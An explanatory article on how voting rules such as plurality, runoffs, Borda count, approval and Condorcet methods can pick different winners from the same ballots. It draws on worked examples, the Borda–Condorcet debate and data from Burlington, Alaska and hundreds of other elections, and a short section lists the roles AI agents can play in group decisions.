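# How Voting Rules Change Group Decisions, and What That Means for AI Agents Acting for Groups

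## What is a voting rule, and what is it for?

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the ballots of many voters into one decision. Public elections are the familiar case, but juries, company boards, hiring committees and friends choosing a restaurant all use some rule, even if nobody has written it down. The study of these procedures, called social choice theory, spans economics, political science, philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Much of it deals with the fact that reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so a group that has voted may still not know who won until it decides how to count.

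The options are what the voters choose among, such as candidates, policies or restaurants. A ballot is what one voter submits, which may be a single option, a set of options or a full ranking from best to worst. All the ballots together make up the profile, and a voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner, a ranking or, if there are ties, a set of winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule strictly as this matching of profiles to results, so two ways of counting that always give the same result are the same rule.

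### Counting eleven ballots

Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, imagined a university department of eleven people choosing its next chair from three candidates, A, B and C. Suppose that all eleven vote honestly and rank the candidates like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, the most widely used rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Five voters rank A first, four rank C first and two rank B first, so A becomes chair.

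A two-round runoff starts the same way, but unless someone has more than half the votes, the top two go on to a second vote. France elects its president this way. In the department example, B drops out, both of B's supporters prefer C to A, and C wins 6–5. Instant runoff uses one round of ranked ballots. It eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats the count until one option has a majority. With three options, the two runoffs agree if nobody changes their mind between rounds, because removing the weakest of three is the same as keeping the top two. With four, they can elect different winners. In a 19-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, A wins the two-round runoff 10–9. Instant runoff on the same ballots elects D, who starts third in first places but overtakes B by gaining the weakest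 candidate's votes.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. Each option gets one point for every option below it on each ballot, so with three options a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. C scores 12, B 11 and A 10, so C wins again. In *On elections by ballot*, the French naval officer and mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proved that holding a separate vote between each pair of options, and adding up all the votes each option receives, gives the same totals. C would get six votes against A and six against B, which makes 12. Borda preferred the ranked ballot because the number of separate votes grows quickly with the number of candidates.

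In approval voting, each voter marks every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking does not show which options a voter accepts, so the table does not determine the winner. If all eleven voters mark their top two, B wins with nine marks to C's eight and A's five. If they all mark only their favourite, the count is the same as under plurality and A wins. C wins with eight marks to A's five if the A-B-C voters mark only A, the C-B-A voters mark only C, and the other four mark their top two. Theorists have argued for decades about whether this flexibility is good or bad.

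The pairwise votes also give a standard for judging the winners. A Condorcet winner, named after the marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the department example, C is the Condorcet winner, beating both A and B 6–5. Plurality gives the job to A, who loses to both B and C by the same margin. Some rules, such as the Schulze method, always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Plurality, both runoffs, Borda and approval can fail to elect that option.

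### Why two options are easy

With only two options, nearly all of this disagreement disappears, because plurality, the runoffs and Borda reduce to majority rule. Approval does too, since a voter who marks both options or neither has no effect on the result.

There is also a strong argument that majority rule is the right place to end up. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, started from four conditions that a fair rule for two options might have to meet:

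- The rule gives a result for every possible profile (universal domain).
- If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same (anonymity).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied, and some voters move towards it while nobody moves away, it wins outright (positive responsiveness).

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Three voters who each choose between two options can produce eight profiles, and a rule can assign each profile a win for either side or a tie. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, and the theorem excludes all but one.

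Suppose ten voters choose between A and B. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. A 5–5 split must be a tie, because if all ten voters switched sides, neutrality would require the result to flip, but the totals would be the same and so would the result. If one voter then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner at 6–4, and the same step applies at 7–3 and beyond. The argument for an odd number of voters is similar but slightly longer.

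Voting rules used in practice often break one of the conditions, and the theorem helps to show what they give up. Giving large shareholders extra votes violates anonymity. Requiring two thirds to change a constitution violates neutrality, because it favours the status quo. If neither side can win without two thirds, the rule violates positive responsiveness, because the vote can stay deadlocked even after a voter changes their mind.

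### What goes wrong at three

Naming a favourite reveals a voter's full ranking only when there are two options. With three, a vote for A doesn't show whether the voter prefers B or C, which was Borda's main complaint about plurality. In his example, eight of 21 electors vote for A, seven for B and six for C. A wins, though the other 13 all rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

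Borda also worked out how large a plurality must be to guarantee a win under his count. With three options, the worst case for A is that every voter who puts A first puts B second, and everyone else puts B first and A last. If A has y of the E first places, A's Borda score is 2y and B's is 2(E − y) + y, so A stays ahead only if y is more than two thirds of E. With four options the threshold rises to three quarters. Someone who doubts that Borda's count is the right standard need not accept these thresholds. An option with just over half the first places already beats every rival head-to-head.

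Goodin and List proved in 2006 that if ballots are simplified so that voters can only name one option or abstain, plurality is the only rule that meets May's conditions, even with more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this restriction hides the interesting problems. That seems right, because the department's voters still have opinions about their second choices even if the ballot doesn't record them.

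Collecting full rankings and comparing the options in pairs does not solve the problem either. Suppose 13 voters rank the options A-B-C, 14 rank them B-C-A and 12 rank them C-A-B. These ballots produce the totals in an example from the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*: A beats B 25–14, B beats C 27–12, and C beats A 26–13. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a majority cycle, which can happen only with three or more options. No option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

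### From the French Academy to Arrow

Borda belonged to the French Royal Academy of Sciences, which elected its new members, and he thought its plurality votes could pick the wrong person. Histories usually date his complaint to 1770 because he recalled in a footnote that he had presented the idea on 16 June of that year. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reported that no historian has found any trace of this presentation in the archives, but thought it realistic that Borda had raised the subject around then, when the Academy was discussing its own reform. The documented story begins on 14 July 1784, when Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of majority decisions. Borda read his memoir to the Academy a week later, and Condorcet quickly had it printed in the volume for 1781, which was still in press. Condorcet's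 book came out in 1785. In it he argued for head-to-head majorities and described the cycle.

According to the biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*, the Academy adopted Borda's count around year VI of the Revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and had apparently dropped it by year VIII, under Bonaparte's influence. Later scholars largely forgot both men's work on voting. In *The French Connection*, Barnett repeats Iain McLean's remark that the theory of voting has been discovered four times and lost three times. Medieval churchmen were the first to discover it, and Lewis Carroll was the third. The fourth was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of plausible conditions on every profile.

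### Settling a difference or finding an answer

Borda and Condorcet had different ideas of what a vote does. Brian points out that Borda's memoir deals only with the arithmetic of votes. Condorcet wrote about truth and probability, and he had juries in mind as well as elections. By Barnett's account, he believed that even an election has a correct winner, the candidate who would best serve the common good.

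Sometimes voters want different things. If six friends want Thai food and five want pizza, the five aren't mistaken, because no answer is correct before the vote. The natural way to judge a rule in such cases is by how it treats the voters and the options, as May's conditions do. Philosophers call this a procedural standard. At other times voters all want the truth about some question but disagree about what it is. Jurors, for example, must decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and even an eleven-to-one majority can be wrong. A rule for juries is good to the extent that it produces correct verdicts, which philosophers call an epistemic standard.

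The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a 1986 passage in which the political philosopher Joshua Cohen sets out three requirements for an epistemic reading of a vote. There must be a standard of correctness that does not depend on the outcome of the vote. The votes must express beliefs about that standard rather than personal preferences. And people must be willing to adjust their beliefs in response to the evidence from other people's votes.

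The right voting rule depends on the kind of vote a group is holding. Giving experts extra votes would be unfair when a group is choosing a restaurant, but it might well help a panel decide whether a technology is safe. The presumption of innocence breaks neutrality, and most people think it should, because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Copying also affects the two kinds of vote differently. If ten people come to want what an eleventh wants, the group has eleven people to satisfy, but if ten jurors merely copy the eleventh, the jury still has only one juror's evidence.

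For two options, both purposes favour majority rule. May's theorem shows that it is fair, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows that it is accurate if the voters judge independently and are each right more often than not. With more options, the fairest rule may not be the most accurate. Many votes also mix the two purposes. Some members of Saari's department might vote for the person they believe would run it best, and others for whoever would give them less teaching, but the ballots wouldn't show each voter's reason.

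### Where AI comes in

AI systems can enter group decisions in four ways:

- Developers train a model on the preferences of many people who disagree with one another, and the training has to merge those preferences into one way of behaving.
- Several AI agents form a committee, in which each agent answers the same question and a rule combines the answers.
- An AI agent votes or deliberates in place of a particular person who is absent, as that person's AI representative.
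- AI agents write the options, for example draft statements for a group to adopt, and then rank them.

A committee of agents that checks software for errors is looking for a correct answer, while an agent that votes on a town budget on a resident's behalf is meant to express what the resident wants. Training data is harder to classify, because a person who compares two of a model's answers may be judging which one is true or may just like one better.

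## How can the same ballots elect five different winners?

In the department example, plurality elected A and several other rules elected C. With more options, the rules can disagree even more. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, presented 55 ballots on five options and asked readers who should win:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
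| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

As the American Mathematical Society points out, five familiar ways of counting these ballots give five different winners.

### The five counts

Under plurality, A wins with 18 votes. B has 12, C has 10, D has 9 and E has 6.

No candidate has the 28 first-place votes needed for a majority, so a two-round runoff holds a second vote between A and B. All 37 voters who don't rank A first rank A last, so B wins 37–18.

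Instant runoff takes four rounds:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

E is eliminated first. Four of E's six ballots go to B and two go to C. D is eliminated next, and all nine of D's ballots go to C, which puts C ahead of B. B is then eliminated, and B's 16 ballots all rank C above A, so C wins 37–18.

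With five options, Borda gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third, one for a fourth and none for a fifth. D has 9 first places, 18 seconds, 18 thirds and 10 fourths, so it scores 36 + 54 + 36 + 10 = 136. E scores 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72, so D wins.

Finally, E is the Condorcet winner. E beats A 37–18, B 33–22, C 36–19 and D 28–27.

The head-to-head votes contain no cycle. E beats everyone, D beats everyone but E, C beats B and A, and B beats only A. That order, E-D-C-B-A, is the reverse of the plurality order. But if just one of the 12 B-E-D-C-A voters swapped D and E, D would become the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner, and only four options could win. The example doesn't show how often real ballots produce disagreements like this.

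### What each rule leaves out

All five counts are correct. They produce different winners because each rule uses different information from the ballots and discards the rest.

| Rule | What counts | What doesn't count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | Everything below first place | A |
| Two-round runoff | First places, then the order of the two finalists | All other comparisons | B |
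| Instant runoff | The highest option still in the race on each ballot | Choices below an option that is still in the race | C |
| Borda count | The rank of every option on every ballot | Which particular rivals are above or below it | D |
| Head-to-head votes | The order of each pair on every ballot | How far apart the two options are | E |

E loses under the first three rules despite its broad support. Every voter ranks E in the top three, and no other option comes close. But only six voters rank E first, so E doesn't reach the second round of a two-round runoff and is eliminated first in an instant runoff.

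D loses the instant runoff for a different reason. Eighteen voters rank D second, but their ballots stay with A until the end, so their preference for D is never counted and D is eliminated with nine votes. A would lose to any opponent 37–18, so whoever faces A in the final round of either runoff wins.

A small change to the elimination step changes the result again. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed eliminating the option with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. A is eliminated first, with 37 last places. D then has 27 first places, one short of a majority, so the count continues. B is eliminated next with 29 last places, then C with 34, and E beats D 28–27 in the final round.

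Borda and the head-to-head votes disagree because Borda also counts the gaps between D and E on each ballot. A voter who ranks D directly above E gives D one more point than E, and a voter who puts one option between them gives D two more. Of the 27 voters who prefer D, nine have C in between, so D gains 27 + 9 = 36 points on E. Of the 28 who prefer E, six have an option in between, so E gains 28 + 6 = 34. D therefore wins by two points under Borda, even though one more voter prefers E.

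### Changing only the points

The five rules work in quite different ways, but even rules from a single family, such as points schemes, can pick different winners from the same ballots. In a points scheme, each rank on the ballot is worth a fixed number of points, a higher rank is never worth less than a lower one, and the highest total wins. Plurality, Borda and "vote for two" are all points schemes.

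Even with only three options, the same ballots can elect different winners under different rules. In Saari's example, eleven department members ranked the options, three as A-B-C, two as A-C-B, two as B-C-A and four as C-B-A. A won under plurality, B won when everyone marked their top two, and C won under Borda.

To see what happens in between, let a first place be worth one point, a last place nothing, and a second place some value s between zero and one. A has five first places and no second places, so A's total is always 5. B's total is 2 + 7s and C's is 4 + 4s. As s rises, the order changes three times:

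| Value of a second place | Order of finish |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| More than 2/3 | B, C, A |

Plurality corresponds to s = 0, Borda to s = 1/2, and vote-for-two to s = 1. As s varies, the same eleven ballots produce seven different results, including the ties at the three boundaries.

Saari built the example by starting with one C-B-A voter and adding ten more in pairs with opposite rankings. Three pairs consist of an A-B-C voter and a C-B-A voter, and the other two consist of an A-C-B voter and a B-C-A voter. Under Borda, the voters in each pair cancel out, as one might expect of two people who disagree about everything. Each pair gives every candidate two points, so the one remaining voter decides the order. Under plurality, an A-B-C voter and a C-B-A voter give one vote each to A and C and none to B.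 Under vote-for-two, they give two votes to B and one each to A and C. The pair produces a tie only when a second place is worth exactly half a first place. Saari showed that, with three options, such pairs cause all the differences among points schemes.

### Millions of rankings from one profile

Saari (1991) showed in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* that changing the points can produce up to (n − 1)(n − 1)! different strict rankings (rankings without ties) of n options from one profile. For every whole number from one to that maximum, there is a profile that produces exactly that many.

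For three candidates, the maximum is 2 × 2! = 4 rankings, which the department example reaches. Each candidate's total changes at a constant rate as s rises, so any two candidates can change places at most once. Three candidates form three pairs, so the order can change at most three times, giving at most four rankings.

With ten options, a single set of ballots can produce up to 9 × 9!, or 3,265,920, different rankings, depending on the points scheme. That is nine tenths of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The first round of France's 2002 presidential election had 16 candidates, for which the maximum is over 19 trillion. With four or more options, there are also sets of ballots for which each option can finish in any position, from first to last, depending on the points scheme. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how common they are.

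The proof relies on the fact that every points scheme is a mixture of "vote-for-k" rules, in which each voter gives one point to each of their top k options. Borda's 4-3-2-1-0 is the simplest mixture because it adds up vote-for-one, vote-for-two, vote-for-three and vote-for-four. A voter's first choice earns a point in all four counts, their second choice in three, and so on.

Any other scheme works the same way, with different weights. First subtract the last-place points from every rank, which takes the same amount from every option and changes nothing. Then the weight on vote-for-one is the gap between first-place and second-place points, the weight on vote-for-two is the gap between second and third, and so on down the ballot. Since totals simply add up, knowing an option's score under each vote-for-k rule is enough to calculate its score under every points scheme. Malkevitch's ballots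 give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for one | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Vote for two | 18 | 26 | 21 | 27 | 18 |
| Vote for three | 18 | 26 | 21 | 45 | 55 |
| Vote for four | 18 | 37 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Borda (the sum) | 72 | 101 | 107 | 136 | 134 |

An option that won all four of the vote-for-k counts would win under every points scheme. Here the counts disagree, so the winner depends on how much weight each count gets. Vote-for-one elects A, Borda elects D and vote-for-three elects E. Adding the first two rows gives a 2-1-0-0-0 scheme, which elects B with 38 points to 36 each for A and D. Adding the first and fourth rows gives 2-1-1-1-0, which elects C with 65 points to D's 64 and E's 61. Someone who could choose the points after seeing these ballots could therefore elect any of the five options without using runoffs or head-to-head votes.

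### Should the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner win?

Borda and Condorcet would at least have agreed that A should lose. An option that loses to every rival gets less than half the votes in each head-to-head contest, so its Borda score is below average and it can't win. Saari proved that, with three options, the Borda count is the only points scheme that never elects such an option.

That leaves D and E, and the two sides disagree about which should win. The strongest reason to elect E is that a majority prefers E to each alternative. If the group elected D, 28 of the 55 voters would want to replace D with E. If D and E had been the only options, almost everyone would have accepted majority rule and E would have won. Defenders of the Condorcet winner don't see why the voters' opinions of C should reverse that result when C isn't going to win.

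Condorcet himself made a version of this objection in 1785, in a passage that Barnett translates. He did not name Borda, referring only to "a celebrated Geometer", and historians have found no reply. His example had 81 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals head to head, B by 41–40 and C by 60–21, but B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. A has 31 first places and 39 seconds, B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, and both have 11 lasts, so A could outscore B only if a second place were worth more than a first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a more general result, which Peter Fishburn proved in 1974. For any number of options, three or more, there is a set of ballots in which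 the Condorcet winner scores below all, or all but one, of its rivals under every points scheme.

Saari's best argument for Borda uses the same 81 ballots. Three voters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B put each option first once, second once and third once, so they seem to be tied, and the result should not depend on whether they vote. The 81 ballots contain ten such triples, plus one that runs the other way (A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C). Removing all eleven triples leaves 48 voters, who all rank C last. Of these, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. On this view, B is the right winner, and A's one-vote majority over B is a side effect of voters who should have cancelled out.

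A smaller example shows the problem for Condorcet's side more clearly. One voter ranks the options A-B-C and two rank them B-A-C, so B is the Condorcet winner. Six more voters then join, two with each ranking in the first triple, and A now beats both B and C 5–4. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must therefore switch from B to A, even though the six new voters, as a group, appear to favour nobody. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also leave the result unchanged whenever such triples join.

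Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, replied that these voters aren't tied when options are compared in pairs. In the triple A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, so the six newcomers favour A over B by 4–2. Someone who thinks elections should be about comparing pairs has no reason to ignore that margin. By contrast, removing two voters with exactly opposite rankings takes one vote from each side of every comparison, so supporters of both Borda and Condorcet can accept it. Whether a cyclic triple should cancel too depends on whether the aim is to measure each option's overall standing or to respect comparisons between pairs. Saari's argument assumes the first aim, so it can't persuade someone who holds the second.

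This reply seems right, but it also weakens the claim that Condorcet's standard is obviously correct. A's majority over B in the 81-voter example comes from voters who, as a group, also favour B over C and C over A. Condorcet's defenders can insist on counting the preference for A over B, but they can't say that the triples give A an overall advantage.

Condorcet's standard has another drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes give a group of voters a result they like better if they don't vote than if they vote honestly. This can't happen under Borda, because an honest ballot always gives more points to the options the voter prefers.

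### Do the options in between matter?

Another defense of Borda's rule starts from strength of preference. Borda gave each step up the ranking the same value because he saw no reason to think a voter's first choice was further above the second than the second was above the third. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, developed a modern argument that also starts from not knowing how strong a voter's preferences are. Suppose an outsider knows a voter's ranking but nothing else about the options. If the voter ranks z between x and y, the outsider should expect a larger gap between x and y than if z were above or below both. So the ranking gives some evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one option to another.

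In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank the options x-z-y and 55% rank them y-x-z. For every hundred voters, x gets 145 Borda points and y gets 110, so x wins. If the first group instead ranks them x-y-z, y wins with 155 points to 145. Every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, but the first group now seems to care less about the difference between them.

In Maskin's version of this idea, the group's order of two options may depend only on how each voter ranks them and on how many other options the voter puts between them. He proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several mild ones that nearly all standard rules meet, such as treating all voters equally and all options equally. The theorem covers rules that rank every option, and it assumes a continuous mass of voters. Maskin left open whether a similar result holds in general for rules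 that only pick a winner.

The same example also shows why many people reject Borda. In the first case, y loses even though 55% of voters rank it first. Rankings also show strength of preference only on average. If z is nearly identical to y, a voter who ranks x-z-y may see no larger gap between x and y than one who ranks x-y-z, but Borda still counts the first voter's gap as twice the second's. The argument for Borda is strongest when a group chooses its rule before it knows the options, which is the situation Maskin has in mind, and weaker when everyone can see that some options are close substitutes.

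Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other. So some people will lose under one defensible rule when they would have won under another.

The dispute remains even when the vote is about a question of fact with a correct answer, as Risse explains using work by the economist Peyton Young. Suppose the options have a true ranking, and each voter independently gets each comparison right slightly more often than not. The full ranking that best explains the votes is the one that agrees with the most head-to-head votes. For Malkevitch's ballots, that is E-D-C-B-A. But if the group only wants the single option most likely to be the best, and the voters are barely better than chance, it should choose the Borda winner, D.

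## How often does the rule decide the winner in real elections?

Researchers can estimate how often rules disagree, as they do on Malkevitch's 55 ballots, by making an assumption about how voters' rankings vary and then calculating. Saari and Tataru did this for three options and a very large electorate in which the six possible rankings are, on average, equally common. Saari reports that they found a 0.69 probability that the order of finish depends on the points scheme. The same ballots allow two different strict rankings with probability 0.44, three with probability 0.19, and four, as in the department example, with probability 0.06.

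The 0.69 includes cases in which only the second and third options switch places. The chance that the winner changes is about 0.47, which follows from the same figures. As second place earns more points, each pair of options can swap at most once. A single swap, which has probability 0.44, is equally likely to involve the top two or the bottom two, because reversing every ballot converts one case into the other. Half of that 0.44, or 0.22, therefore counts toward a change of winner. Two or three swaps must include at least one between the top two, so their probabilities, 0.19 and 0.06, count in full.

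Both figures describe a close contest. If the electorate even slightly favours the same option under both plurality and vote-for-two, the chance that points schemes elect different winners approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The theorem also covers only points schemes, so the best evidence on runoffs and head-to-head votes comes from real ballots.

### Burlington, 2009

When a city elects its mayor by instant runoff, it collects rankings that researchers can count again under other rules. Burlington, Vermont, did this in 2009 with five candidates. The last three were Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, Andy Montroll, a Democrat, and Kurt Wright, a Republican. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots after the removal of the other two:

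| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,043 | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
| 371 | Kiss | Wright | Montroll |
| 568 | Kiss | – | – |
| 1,332 | Montroll | Kiss | Wright |
| 767 | Montroll | Wright | Kiss |
| 455 | Montroll | – | – |
| 495 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll |
| 1,513 | Wright | Montroll | Kiss |
| 1,289 | Wright | – | – |

Burlington, Vermont, used instant-runoff voting to elect its mayor in 2009. When three candidates remained, Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was therefore eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright 4,314–4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate one-on-one. More voters preferred him to Kiss, by 4,067–3,477, and to Wright, by 4,597–3,668.

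Plurality would have elected Wright, so three rules give three winners. If candidates left off a ballot get no points, Kiss would not have won this three-way contest under any points scheme. Wright would have won if a second-place ranking were worth less than about 0.31 of a first-place ranking, and Montroll would have won if it were worth more.

Burlington repealed instant runoff after this election, though it was holding ranked elections again by 2023.

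### Alaska, 2022

Alaska first used instant runoff in August 2022, to fill its vacant US House seat. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reports 75,799 first-place votes for Peltola, 58,973 for Palin and 53,810 for Begich. Begich was eliminated, and 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. The other 11,290 ranked nobody else. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

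Begich would have beaten either opponent head-to-head, Peltola by 87,859–79,451 and Palin by 101,217–63,618. Most Peltola voters and most Palin voters ranked him second, but he had 5,163 fewer first-choice votes than Palin, so instant runoff eliminated him before counting those second choices. Plurality would have elected Peltola, as instant runoff did. Begich would have won if Palin had not been on the ballot, and the next section discusses this effect.

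Begich's head-to-head majority over Peltola looks real, even though 21,272 voters, more than twice his margin, ranked only Palin and so expressed no preference between the other two. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola to reverse the result, and among Palin voters who did name a second choice, 90% named Begich. Whether that majority should have made him the winner is a separate question. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Peltola's supporters could have objected that she had the most first-place votes by a wide margin.

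The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and she won.

Alaska still uses the system. In November 2026, its voters rejected a measure that would have brought back party primaries and single-choice ballots. The unofficial count on 13 November was 53.52% to 46.48% against repeal (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Another repeal attempt failed narrowly in 2024 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*).

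### Counting hundreds of elections

Burlington and Alaska are famous among voting theorists partly because such cases are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 US elections for public office, held between 2004 and 2022, in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. One had no Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner lost in two of the other 181 (1.1%), Burlington and Alaska.

Leaving out elections with a first-round majority makes sense because an option with more than half the first places wins under all the main rules: plurality, either runoff, and any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) covers 421 US elections from 2004 to 2023. Of these, 228 had a majority winner and 419 had a Condorcet winner.

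A later count, *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), covers 538 US elections up to 2024, including 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association. The same two elections as before had no Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet winner lost in the same two others. The three US collections overlap heavily, so they amount to one growing body of evidence. Todd and Volić also examined elections in Scotland and Australia.

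Surveys can provide some evidence for countries that don't use ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They derived each respondent's ranking from ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Only one election, Peru's in 2011, had a cycle at the top. Even that one is doubtful, because about 70% of 10,000 new samples drawn from the same respondents had no cycle.

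| Source | Elections | No Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 US, no first-round majority | 1 | 2 of 181 (1.1%) |
| Fox and Bruyns | 421 US | 2 | 2.6% to 5.5% under five versions of Borda |
| Todd and Volić | 538 US | 2 | 2 of 536 (0.4%) |
| Todd and Volić | 1,070 Scottish council, mostly for several seats | 14 | – |
| Todd and Volić | 328 Australian | 0 | – |
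| Barbaro and Kurella | 253 national, from surveys | 1 | – |

The percentages for Fox and Bruyns are higher because they describe what would have happened under Borda. The five versions of Borda differ in how many points each rank earns and how they treat candidates left off a ballot. All five chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections (91%).

Instant runoff nearly always elects the Condorcet winner in practice. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* also found this in about 4,000 real ranked elections, and its researchers think choosing between instant runoff and a Condorcet method will make little practical difference.

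The choice of rule can still change the winner. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 study by McCune and McCune that compared many pairs of rules on US ranked ballots. The pair that agreed least, plurality and one version of Borda, chose the same winner only about 76% of the time. Cycles are rare, but even without one, plurality can pass over the option that beats every other head-to-head. According to the surveys, the liberal party D66 was such a Condorcet winner in the Dutch elections of 2010, 2017 and 2021, though it got only 7%, 12% and 15% of the votes. The Netherlands allocates seats in proportion to votes, so D66 was not denied a victory, but a single-winner plurality vote on the same preferences would not have elected it.

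### Trying other ballots in France

A recount can't show how people would have voted on a different kind of ballot, so Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten ran an unofficial approval vote alongside the first round of France's 2002 presidential election. They invited voters in Orsay, near Paris, and in the village of Gy-les-Nonains to fill in an approval ballot after casting their official vote, which allowed only one choice. *A Live Experiment on Approval Voting* (2008) reports that participants approved of about three of the 16 candidates on average.

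In 2012, Antoinette Baujard, Laslier and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg and Louvigny, where voters tried approval voting and several scales of numerical grades (*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, 2014). Because the participants were volunteers from a few towns, the researchers adjusted the results to match the national vote. François Hollande came first under approval, as he had in the official first round. But Marine Le Pen, who officially came third, fell behind both Jean-Luc Mélenchon and François Bayrou. She had many devoted supporters, but few other voters found her acceptable, so she did worse under approval than under plurality.

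The experiments are limited because nothing depended on their outcome and the candidates had campaigned under the official rule. They are still the best evidence here that a different ballot can change the candidates' ranking even when the same candidate wins.

Approval ballots don't rank candidates, so it is hard to tell how often approval voting elects the Condorcet winner. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* used a statistical model to reconstruct the rankings behind seven approval elections. In six of them, the majority preferences formed a consistent order. The reconstructions suggest that approval voting elected the Borda winner every time, and usually the Condorcet winner when there was one.

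### Why the theory and the data differ

The main reason is that real voters are far from evenly spread across the possible rankings. In Alaska, 47,407 people ranked the candidates Peltola-Begich-Palin, while only 3,652 ranked them Palin-Peltola-Begich. Voters share a view of how the candidates line up politically, even when they disagree about which end they prefer.

If that map is a single line from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite, there can be no cycle. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. When an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle voter and everyone to their right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to its right.

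Barbaro and Kurella think this is why cycles are so rare. In their surveys, respondents rated a party almost half a point lower for each step between them and the party on an 11-point left-right scale. That fits the explanation, but there were too few cycles to test it directly.

When voters' preferences follow a left-right line, there is always a Condorcet winner, but instant runoff may not elect that candidate. A candidate in the middle can be eliminated for having too few first places, like E in Malkevitch's example. Roughly the same thing happened to Montroll and Begich. The risk grows when voters cluster at the two ends. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) simulated three-candidate elections and checked how often instant runoff elected the weakest candidate by several measures, such as the lowest Borda score. In most of their models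 this happened at most 5% of the time, and the higher rates came from extremely polarized electorates.

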